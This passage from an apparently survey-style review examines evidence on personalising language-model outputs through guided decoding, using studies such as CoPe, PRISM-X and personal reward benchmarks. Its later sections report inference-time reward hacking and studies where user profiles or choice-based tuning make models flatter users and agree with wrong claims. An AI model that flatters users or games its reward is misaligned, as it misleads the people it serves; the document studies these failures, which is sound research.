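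The studies with high agreement gave both the judge and the human raters an explicit standard, either a profile or a list of criteria. Most simulated-user experiments do the same, so their judges can probably recognise which of two replies is more concise. Judging whether a particular person would want the more concise reply is harder, and even the human ratings don't measure this directly. Zhang, Liu and August's annotators rated replies meant for strangers, whose reactions nobody recorded.

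## Evidence from real people's judgements and writing

Studies with real people can evaluate a method against each person's own writing or preferences. Some test whether the method can reproduce what a person has already written or chosen. Others show people new replies and ask which they prefer. New replies are the better test of a decoding method, because guided decoding produces text that nobody has judged before. But this requires researchers to bring the same people back after the system has learned from them, and most of the evidence comes from existing data instead.

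### Reproducing what someone wrote

Bu and colleagues tested CoPe on five tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks built from people's past writing. The model had to produce a text that a particular person really wrote: a news headline, the title or abstract of a scientific paper, a product review or a Reddit post. ROUGE then measured how closely the two versions matched. The people supplied only their past writing and did not judge the results. With Mistral 7B, the ROUGE-L scores were:

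| Task | Model tuned on other people's texts | With a personal adapter | CoPe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| Paper titles | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

The paper's main result is that CoPe outperformed the model tuned on other people's texts by 10.57%, the average of five percentage gains. The mean score rose from 0.214 to 0.230. CoPe's gain over the model with a personal adapter was 5.67%, which is the fairer comparison because CoPe starts from such an adapter.

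Even the smaller figure reflects both guided decoding and DPO, which CoPe uses to train the adapter further. Bu and colleagues tested the two steps separately on two of the tasks. For abstracts, guided decoding alone raised the score from 0.218 to 0.232, DPO alone raised it to 0.230, and the two together raised it to 0.239. For headlines, all four scores were between 0.181 and 0.184.

CoPe improved on the task-tuned model by an average of 16.33% for abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts, but by only about 1.9% for headlines and titles. (The paper gives 3.89% for headlines and titles, which is the sum of the two gains, not their average.) The gain on the longer texts is surprisingly large given that $\alpha$ was only 0.1, which means decoding strengthened the adapter's effect by just 11%. The same runs used a very strong repetition penalty of 7.0 (1.0 means no penalty), which the paper lists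 among CoPe's own decoding settings. If the other methods ran without it, part of the gain came from suppressing repetition rather than from personalisation.

The test users for each task were the 100 people with the longest histories, which averaged between about 260 and 1,300 past texts depending on the task. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for someone who has just started using a system.

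In one of the paper's examples, a journalist's headline about a photography series named the photographer and ended with the tag "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's headline included both, while the headline from the adapter alone included neither. ROUGE counts the two matches in the same way, although the tag is a writing habit and the name is a fact from the article. A headline that used different words would get no credit, even if the journalist liked it better than the original.

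People's writing also changes over time. LaMP separately evaluates models on users' later texts, but *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that this evaluation does not isolate changes in preference, so it can't establish whether using someone's history keeps helping as their tastes change.

### Predicting choices that people have already made

Most tests on people's choices use the PRISM dataset. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from an AI model, then held up to seven conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset covers 21 models and contains 68,371 ratings. The models were told to keep their answers under 50 words, so participants had little chance to show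 a preference for long, detailed answers.

PRISM is broad but contains little data on each person. *Drift* counted an average of 19.5 usable comparisons per participant, and therefore used only six participants, each with more than 50. It learned their attribute weights from 10 to 40 choices and tested whether the weights predicted the rest. None of the six judged new text, because the researchers considered it practically impossible to find the annotators again.

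The early version of *Drift* reports 70% accuracy from 50 choices, better than a reward model trained on 500. According to the caption of the accompanying graph, this result is for one PRISM participant, but no participant could have supplied close to 500 comparisons. Seven opening messages with four answers each give 42 pairs, and each later turn adds one more. The 500 examples probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from the paper's synthetic personas, whose training sets went up to 500.

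These personas, which are simulated users, also supply *Drift*'s main evidence about generated text. GPT-4 played each persona and labelled an average of 7,645 pairs. A reward model trained on those labels then scored the text that *Drift* produced. The early version of the paper concluded that the method significantly outperformed standard training on preferences, but the abstract of the published version calls its performance "comparable".

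*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* also used PRISM, but steered the model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. Steering towards each user made the model more likely to give the reply that user preferred in about 60% of cases. This was the best result of the versions tested, but with 197 cases its lead over the others was within sampling error.

### Preferences that change with the topic

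Yu and colleagues developed EXACT because they doubted that one profile can describe a person on every topic. Besides the annotator who wanted a list for lasagne and prose for cramming advice, they describe one who compared summaries of Reddit posts. For a post about wedding invitations, this annotator chose a neutral restatement. For one about an insurance dispute, the same annotator chose a fuller story over a bare statement of the claim. (The paper lists the Reddit posts under PRISM and the cookery question under a summarisation dataset, apparently with the labels swapped.)

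Such pairs are weak evidence of changing taste, because the replies differed in more than style. The rejected lasagne reply gave no recipe, saying only that there are many and that the choice depends on personal preference. The annotator may have chosen the other reply just because it answered the question. Likewise, the rejected insurance summary left out that a previous owner had caused the damage.

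Yu and colleagues report that EXACT consistently outperformed other decoding-time methods in predicting choices and in the quality of personalised text. The human data are stored choices from existing datasets. EXACT reuses the attributes from the most similar past question, but PRISM participants held a median of only six conversations, so that question may not be very similar to the new one.

Relying on one past conversation also risks overgeneralising about the user. Zhang, Liu and August had a language model extract lasting facts and preferences from real users' conversations, and annotators marked many of them as doubtful. GPT-5.4 classified 53.9% of the doubtful ones as overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. The share of problematic attributes was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic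 ones, so experiments on simulated users probably make extraction look easier than it is.

Some preferences do carry over between topics. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the PRISM ratings and found that participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features of a reply, especially its length. A method could reasonably store one length preference for all topics and look up other preferences by topic. But six conversations were too few to estimate even the stable weights well.

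### Asking people about new replies

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF by asking people to judge new replies. After PReF had learned from roughly ten answers per person, its replies won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default replies. This is better evidence about personal fit than CLIPer's test, in which six students applied set criteria.

A default reply is a weak baseline, though. Selecting or steering text with any decent reward model may improve it for almost everyone, so the 67% may reflect general improvement as well as personal fit. Comparing PReF with the same system using an average person's weights would separate the two.

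In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for tuning and prompting, not guided decoding. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was the generic Llama 3.1 8B, and the second was the same model tuned with DPO on all PRISM participants' choices. The third was tuned on the same choices but also learned a personal code for each participant, equivalent to ten extra tokens placed before the prompt. The fourth was an untuned Llama model, either 8B or 70B, with information about the participant in its prompt.

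Participants first chose the best of four opening replies, then continued all four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100:

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Tuned with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general. The personal code added about 1.5 points out of 100, which was statistically significant, but it made no significant difference to which model participants ranked first after the full conversation. A value function trained on the same few choices per person would be limited by the same lack of data, so there is little reason to expect guided decoding to do much better in this setting.

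Half the participants in the prompting condition got a prompt that described only their demographics, such as age, gender and employment status. The others got a prompt that also summarised their stated preferences and past choices. The demographic version averaged 52 points and the summary version 59, while the generic model's average works out at about 59. The prompts with summaries therefore seem to have made little difference compared with the generic model, and most of prompting's poor result came from the prompts that left the model to infer tastes from demographics.

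Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Opening replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted models, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the tuned ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely than the generic model to be chosen or ranked first, but the model with a personal code kept an advantage over the generic one.

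Stronger personalisation can also put people off. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared replies that drew on memories of the user with replies that did not. Users preferred the replies with memories 43.3% of the time under instructions to personalise conservatively, 38.7% under ordinary instructions and 34.6% under aggressive ones. Even the conservative replies were only slightly more popular than those without memories. Guidance strength might well have a similar limit, beyond which readers find the text too obviously aimed at them.

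PRISM-X also tested simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile, and ranked the four models. Across all participants, the simulated and human results had a correlation of at least 0.98. The simulation was much less accurate for individuals. It picked the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32.3% when it held conversations itself, compared with 25% for random guessing.

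GPT-4o also reversed the order of the two tuned models when given the real conversations. A simulation can therefore detect large differences between methods but misjudge a small benefit from personal data, so the narrow leads over prompting in the experiments with simulated users warrant caution.

### How much knowing the person is worth

Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured how much personal information helps predict participants' held-out choices in the PRISM data. They compared only replies that the same participant had rated for the same prompt, so a difficult question or a generous rater could not distort the result. Adding personal information to a model of what participants liked in general improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a stronger general model improved it by 1.11 points.

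Part of the difficulty is that people's stated preferences don't translate easily into features of text. Participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as creativity and factuality. Those who rated a quality as important tended to favour replies from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on the text measure designed to capture it. Features not covered by the survey, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to ratings as the text measures were.

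This is a problem for guided decoding, which must turn a word such as "creative" into a preference for some tokens over others. More concrete requests matched participants' ratings better. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

Zervas (November 2026) estimates a much larger benefit from knowing the user, though for a system that routes among finished responses rather than guiding decoding. The predicted win rate was 65% with the user and prompt known, and 54% with only the prompt known. Putting people's stated preferences in the prompt did about as well as personalised routing, so a large benefit from knowing the user need not require a special decoding method.

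The estimates from Zervas and the PRISM reanalysis are far apart, but they measure different things. Zervas's estimate is a predicted win rate, which is how well a system would do according to a model of people's preferences. The reanalysis scored predictions against choices people actually made, with only a handful of conversations to learn from. Knowing someone's preferences could help a lot even if six conversations reveal little about them.

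*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) also found large apparent differences between individuals when it ranked language models separately for users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from anonymous models. By one ranking method, the correlation between individual and overall rankings was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near zero or below. With Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess, the correlation was 0.43. The large gap between the two methods suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise in rankings based on few votes.

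People are also inconsistent, which limits how well any method can predict them. PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Kendall's τ, which compares two orderings pair by pair, averaged 0.57, which means the two agreed on about 79% of pairs, ignoring ties. The 70% accuracy that *Drift* reports may therefore be closer to the practical limit than it looks, though predicting choices between single replies is a somewhat different task.

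### Responses that differ only in personal fit

If general quality explains most choices, a test of personal reward models should hold it constant. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset, along with each user's earlier questions. Each question came with a personal rubric, a list of what the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that avoided it, giving 2,830 pairs.

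Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and scored each response from 1 to 5. They sent 156 pairs back for rewriting in the first round and 26 in the second. The average scores for the three subject areas fell within these ranges:

| Response | Factual | Relevant | Helpful | Meets the personal rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rubric | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
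| Avoids the rubric | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

The people who judged the new responses here were not the people who had asked the questions. The scores confirm that the two responses differ mainly in personal fit and are close, but not equal, in general quality. Responses that followed the rubric scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness, perhaps because it is hard to be fully helpful while avoiding what the user wanted to know.

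Ma and colleagues then tested how often reward models preferred the response that followed the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76% depending on the subject area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74%. Reward models designed for personalisation and tuned from Llama 3.1 8B did worse, at 49% to 68%.

The paper presents the best score, 75.94%, as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But in the main test, the standard reward models, including Gemini, did not receive the user's profile. If the responses differed only in how well they suited a particular person, a model that knew nothing about that person should be right half the time.

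Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to overlap between personal rubrics and what most people want, and the gap in helpfulness probably contributes too. They left the profile out because standard reward models were less accurate with it. The scores therefore measure how well models recognise a generally satisfying answer more than how well they predict what a particular person wants. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a reward model consistently fails for some people.

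A reward model that ranks stored pairs well may still lead to poor text when a system optimises for its score. Ma and colleagues therefore used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and PPO tuning, and evaluated the resulting text. Scores on their benchmark correlated significantly more strongly with the quality of this text than scores on earlier personal benchmarks did. Part of the correlation arises because personal rubrics defined both the benchmark's correct answers and the quality of the generated text. Neither test used the reward models to guide individual tokens or partial drafts, which would also require accurate scores for unfinished text.

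### Choices, lasting satisfaction and moral values

A reply that someone chooses today may not serve them well over months of use. In PRISM-X, tuning on people's choices made the models more flattering and agreeable, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale as scored by GPT-5.4, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants rewarded both traits. With length and other traits held constant, each additional point of flattery and agreement was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. A decoder guided by the same choices would presumably favour the same kind of text.

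Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of these traits, but their experiment could not measure those effects. The new test took place two years after the original choices, but it was a single session averaging 52 minutes. To measure lasting satisfaction, researchers would have to follow people for weeks or months as they use a guided assistant, and compare them with people using the same assistant without guidance.

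The two-year gap provides some evidence that stated preferences last. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Fewer than half made any changes, and these were mostly small. However, people's preferences about particular replies may change even if their broad statements remain true.

Choices are even harder to interpret when moral values are involved. PRISM asked participants to hold some of their conversations about their values or about controversial topics, and these make up 61% of the conversations that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed. A participant who asked about assisted dying might have disagreed with a reply's position but picked it because it was clearer or longer. A value function trained on that choice could learn to favour the position too.

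People also differ in how much they want an assistant to reflect their values. Of the seven qualities in the survey, values had the lowest average importance, at 54 out of 100, and the widest spread. A system would need to learn whether a person wants moral agreement from an assistant before trying to provide it, and a choice between two replies doesn't show this.

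## Diagnostic studies: when a personal score misleads generation

A decoder keeps the responses that score highest, so it tends to select those that a personal reward model scores too highly. Several recent studies measure how much this worsens the output by comparing learned scores with a perfect score. Most use best-of-N sampling, which makes the comparison easy.

### Thirty drafts and a perfect selector

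*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) used the same five writing tasks as the tests of CoPe, from headlines to product reviews. Given examples of a user's past writing, a 4B model generated up to 30 responses to each query. A perfect selector then picked the response with the highest ROUGE score against the text the user actually wrote. Learned reward models chose without access to that text. ROUGE therefore stands in for the user's preference, and no user judged the responses.

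On the first two tasks examined, scholarly titles and product reviews, the perfect selector needed only 5 to 10 drafts to beat a model tuned separately for each user. The learned selectors fell far short of it. A shared reward model trained on everyone's data did no better than random choice on titles, and separate reward models for each user did worse than the shared one on reviews.

Zhang and He explain this with a formula for the average true quality of the chosen draft:

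$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\, c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drafts' true quality, $\rho$ is the correlation between learned score and true quality (1 for a perfect selector), and $c$ is a constant. The highest of $N$ random scores lies about $c\sqrt{\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. If true quality rises linearly with the score, the chosen draft's true quality is about $\rho c\sqrt{\ln N}$ standard deviations above average.

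Suppose drafts average 0.20 on ROUGE with a standard deviation of 0.04, and $c = 1$, which is about right for normally distributed quality at these sample sizes. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen draft averages 0.225 when there are 5 drafts and 0.237 when there are 30. With a correlation of −0.2, the averages are 0.190 and 0.185, so extra drafts make the result worse. Even with a positive correlation, doubling the gain from 5 drafts takes 625 drafts, because $\ln 625$ is four times $\ln 5$, whereas doubling the correlation would double the gain with only 5.

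### Flat scores and reversed scores

An average correlation can hide users for whom the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything, and others for whom the scores vary but carry almost no information. Zhang and He count a user in either group as "collapsed" if the correlation is below 0.1. In their test on product reviews, which had only 20 users, five (25%) collapsed with per-user models and none did with the shared model.

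The other failure occurs within single queries, when the reward model ranks the drafts in roughly the wrong order. On scholarly titles, the correlation was negative for 46% of queries with the shared model and 37% with per-user models. Random scores would give a negative correlation for half of all queries, so the 46% mostly indicates that the shared model had little ability to rank titles. But there is some sign of real reversal, since the correlation averaged −0.26 on the affected queries, whereas random scores over 30 independent drafts would average about −0.15 on such queries.

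Both failures lower the effective correlation. If $p_{\text{flat}}$ is the share of collapsed users and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the share of reversed queries among the others, then

$$\rho_{\text{eff}} = (1-p_{\text{flat}})\big[(1-p_{\text{rev}})\,\rho_{+} - p_{\text{rev}}\,|\rho_{-}|\big]$$

where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the average correlations on normal and reversed queries. For the shared model on titles, this is 0.83 × (0.54 × 0.300 − 0.46 × 0.261) ≈ 0.035, so selection achieves almost nothing.

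| Task | Reward model | Collapsed users | Reversed queries | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | Shared | 17% | 46% | 0.04 |
| Titles | Per user | 7% | 37% | 0.09 |
| Titles | Per user, with uncertainty | 0% | 22% | 0.31 |
| Reviews | Shared | 0% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Reviews | Per user | 25% | 19% | 0.16 |
| Reviews | Per user, with uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 0.76 |

The formula's predictions were off by 2.9% on average and 8.8% at worst. These errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem because they are relative to the total ROUGE score. Where selection adds little, a prediction of no gain would look accurate too. The correlations also come from the evaluation data, so the formula is more an explanation of the results than a forecast.

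Both failures are more common when the drafts are close in quality, so picking the wrong one does little harm. Collapse mostly affected users whose drafts were all about equally good. On Reddit posts, the shared model reversed 43.2% of queries with a narrow spread in quality but only 7.8% of those with a wide spread.

For headlines, however, selecting a draft can work substantially worse than picking one at random. With a strong prompt, a random draft averaged 0.376 on ROUGE, while the shared model's choice among 30 drafts averaged 0.316.

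### A reward model that also estimates its uncertainty

Zhang and He's remedy is to have each per-user reward model output two numbers for a draft, a predicted quality $m$ and a variance $v$. If $q$ is the draft's true quality, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(q-m)^2}{2v}$$

The correction to $m$ is proportional to $(m-q)/v$. When a training example is hard to predict, the model can raise the variance $v$ to weaken that example's influence. The logarithm penalises high variance, which stops the model from raising $v$ for every example. Zhang and He argue that ordinary squared error instead pushes the model towards a constant guess for some users and towards fitting accidental patterns for others.

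The variance is used only in training. Selection uses $m$ alone, and penalising uncertain drafts at that stage did not help. A second part of the loss, the ranking loss, trains the model to separate the best drafts from the rest. On headlines, the uncertainty loss alone produced a little over half of the total gain, and the ranking loss helped only when combined with it.

When choosing from 30 drafts, the new reward model closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random choice and the perfect selector, across five tasks and two ways of prompting. On product reviews, for example, random choice averaged 0.259, the new model 0.337 and the perfect selector 0.352.

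It is less clear how much of this gain comes from personalisation. The main comparison has no shared model trained with the uncertainty loss, so it can't separate the effect of the new loss from that of training on one person's data. The drafts were sampled at a temperature of 1.5 or 1.7, which probably produced some poor text that any competent scorer should avoid. The method also needs a long user history. On headlines, a random draft averaged about 0.128, while the draft chosen from 30 averaged 0.179 with all of a user's training data but only 0.141 with half of it.

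General-purpose language models were not a good substitute. When one was given a description of the user and pairs of headline drafts to compare, its choice matched the ROUGE ranking 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

### From choosing drafts to guiding tokens

Zhang and He's formula describes a choice among independent, finished drafts, whereas token-wise guidance changes the distribution at every step and relies on scores for unfinished text. Their diagnosis plausibly extends to token-wise guidance, since a value function that reverses the order of candidates would push each token the wrong way, and small errors accumulate over tokens. But this is an inference, because a correlation measured on finished drafts doesn't establish how reliable the scores are on unfinished ones.

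Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, used one scorer in both ways. Their "factorised" ranking model takes three vectors from the language model that wrote the drafts, which are its internal states at the end of the query, the user's profile and the response. A small network with between 1 and 30 million parameters turns these vectors into a score. It learns from 64 drafts per prompt, each labelled with its ROUGE-L score against the user's own text.

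Across nine datasets, the perfect selector kept improving as the number of drafts rose to 64. The best of four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters achieved at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets, even though its input included the user's profile. The small ranker, with 30 million parameters, beat all four on every dataset. It achieved 45% to 94% of the gain of an 8B reward model tuned on the same drafts. Suitable training data therefore mattered more than size. Ma and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in *Personalized RewardBench*, where the 20B version of one reward model was less accurate than the 7B version in all three subject areas.

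The ranker guides token choice only when the base model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. The decoder calculates which change in the internal state would raise the ranker's score, converts that change into an adjustment to the logits, and picks the token with the highest adjusted logit. On short texts and long answers, this method performed about as well as choosing the best of 2 to 4 drafts. On explanations of recommendations, it matched the best of 1 or 2. On news headlines, it did worse than a single sampled draft.

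Even this modest gain may not all come from the ranker. The drafts were sampled randomly, while guided decoding always chose the top token, which often raises ROUGE by itself. Changing the uncertainty threshold changed how often the ranker intervened but barely affected the final score, which also suggests that some of the gain came from elsewhere.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested token-wise guidance with personal rewards directly, using the ARGS rule. The task was to write the title of a scientific paper in its author's style. These are results for a 7B model, with ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100:

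| Guidance | Reward model's accuracy on stored pairs | Win rate over unguided text by its own score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM (shared) | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRE, alternative training | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| PReF, adapted for decoding | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| None, with retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

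LoRE builds each user's reward as a mixture of shared ones. Its accuracy was 19 points below the shared reward model's, but the two produced equally good titles. The alternative version of LoRE matched the shared model's accuracy but produced the worst titles in the table, though its results varied widely between training runs. With GenARM, the guided text almost always scored higher on the method's own measure, while ROUGE fell slightly. Higher scores in the main test of ARGS could also have occurred without better text.

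The stored pairs may explain part of the mismatch. Each rejected title came from a paper on a similar topic, so a reward model could often identify it by subject matter, without using style at all. The base model already writes titles about the right subject, so detecting subject matter adds little during decoding. LoRE and the shared model also had nearly identical ROUGE scores at every model size, which suggests that their rewards rarely changed which token was selected.

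Token-wise guidance did better on Reddit summaries with two opposing style preferences, where Rezk and colleagues tested whether the decoding rule's total score favoured the response a user had chosen. With LoRE, the score favoured the chosen response 81% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the base model's probabilities alone. The test involved only ranking existing text, not writing new text.

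Value-guided decoding can fail even without personalisation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that the value function from Controlled Decoding failed to improve Llama 3 8B in two evaluations, regardless of guidance strength, reward model or amount of data, while ARGS improved the model in both. The same value-function design had worked in two other evaluations with responses from a different model, so success in one setting does not reliably predict success in another.

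### Reward models that ignore which response the user chose

A personal reward model can also fail to reflect the preferences shown in a user's past choices. Many such models receive these choices in the prompt, as pairs of responses labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels so that the history described someone with the opposite taste. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Removing the history sharply lowered accuracy on training data, so the models did use it, but which response the user had preferred had little effect on their predictions.

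Their remedy is test-time training, which makes a small temporary change to the reward model's weights for each user. Let $\mathbf{k}_c$ and $\mathbf{k}_r$ be internal vectors for a chosen and a rejected response, and $\mathbf{v}$ a direction associated with high reward. Each past choice changes one weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\, \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}_c - \mathbf{k}_r)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. New responses that resemble the chosen one then score higher, and those that resemble the rejected one score lower. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change. In the experiment it reversed 78% of predictions. The rest presumably stayed the same because the personal change was too small to outweigh the shared model's original preference.

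With a 0.5B model, accuracy on the three benchmarks was 75.4%, 64.0% and 61.3%, compared with 53.3%, 60.5% and 51.1% when the history was included in the prompt. All the users were simulated, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not use the rewards to generate text. Given the results from Rezk and colleagues, more accurate ranking may not lead to better writing.

Examples in the prompt worked best for writing titles in one study but poorly for predicting choices in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ. A model can imitate an author's titles by copying features of the examples, but to predict a choice it needs to know which response was preferred in each example.

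### When a higher score means a worse response

Zhang and He's formula assumes a straight-line relationship between score and quality, so more drafts either always help or always hurt. In experiments, however, quality often rises with the number of drafts and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

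One paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward in best-of-N sampling has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but its theorem also allows the true reward to improve steadily. Which of these happens depends on the highest-scoring responses.

Suppose $u$ is a draft's rank by learned score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and its true quality is $u - 0.6u^{20}$. Quality then rises with the score over most of the range but falls among the top 12% of drafts. The averages work out as follows:

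| Drafts | Average rank by learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.95 in this example, yet choosing among 100 drafts by score is barely better than taking one at random. A reward model needs to be accurate among the top candidates, which overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

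Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the turning point and stopping there. This requires a set of responses with both learned and true rewards, which a developer can collect once for a general reward model but would rarely have for a single user. Another option is to combine several reward models, which reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

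The same paper notes that best-of-N sampling stays close to the base model unless $N$ is enormous. Token-wise guidance has no such built-in limit, so over-optimisation could well begin sooner. PAD's results, for instance, deteriorated under strong guidance. Berdoz and colleagues warn that maximising implicit token values without restriction typically produces degenerate text.

### Fit, flattery and accuracy

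Even a perfect measure of what someone likes could make responses worse in other ways, because people sometimes like being told they are right. The best measurements of this problem come from models that receive information about the user in the prompt, and none of them cover value-guided decoding.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as flattering if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the share of flattering answers without any context, and the estimated change in percentage points with the user's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them:

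| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' content. Some of the effect wasn't personal, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised flattery by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. In a separate test, two of the models explained political issues. Their explanations moved closer to a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, so better knowledge of a user can increase this kind of mirroring.

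Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how user profiles affect inappropriate agreement, which they defined as agreeing with a claim that called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and tested 14 models. Placing a matching one-paragraph profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while another user's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was no smaller when more was at stake for the user.

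Condensing a user's history may add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems made models side with users against the correct answer more often than reading the earlier chat did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests for a subtler error, in which an assistant confirms a memory that the user never shared.

Training on people's choices can also teach flattery, as it did in PRISM-X. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. The preferred response was the more agreeable of the two slightly more often than the rejected one was, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. Pooled training averages people's tastes for agreement, whereas a personal reward model would reward agreement for anyone who particularly likes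 it.

Named attributes carry a similar risk. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded responses that "validate their views". Tuning a small model on these criteria produced 6 points more inappropriate agreement than tuning it on criteria for the opposite quality. They had picked this value and 19 others because they expected such an effect, while randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, a decoder that steers towards "empathetic" could easily steer towards agreement too.

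### Keeping a fixed safety score beside the personal one

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, argue that users' preferences should operate within limits that users can't change. They propose three levels: legal restrictions that apply to everyone, further rules chosen by the provider, and the individual's preferences within those limits. Value-guided decoding seems well suited to this because a developer can keep one safety score for all users and vary only the personal score.

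Adding a personal score to a safety score doesn't set a firm limit on how unsafe a continuation can be. Suppose one continuation scores 0.9 for personal fit and 0.2 for safety, while another scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the safer one ranks higher. For a user whose personal scores are twice as large, the totals are 2.0 and 1.5, and the less safe one ranks higher. A fixed weight on safety works for everyone only if the developer also caps the personal score.

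A threshold is stricter, because the decoder can discard any candidate with a safety score below 0.5, however well it suits the user. To apply a threshold to unfinished text, the decoder needs a value function that predicts whether the finished response will be safe. An experiment with harmful requests by Liu, Li and colleagues suggests that such a function can help, but they did not combine it with a personal score.

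Selection can also magnify a filter's mistakes. Suppose 10% of drafts are harmful and the filter misses 5% of those. A single draft then has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and getting through. With 30 independent drafts, the chance that at least one harmful draft gets through is 14%. If the user's personal score favours such drafts, the decoder will pick one whenever it gets through.

An ordinary safety score would also miss most flattery, because telling someone that they handled an argument well isn't obviously dangerous. A separate score for inappropriate agreement would have to detect when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader used labels for the validity of each claim, which a decoder in ordinary use wouldn't have.

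## Computing cost, access to models and use in deployed assistants

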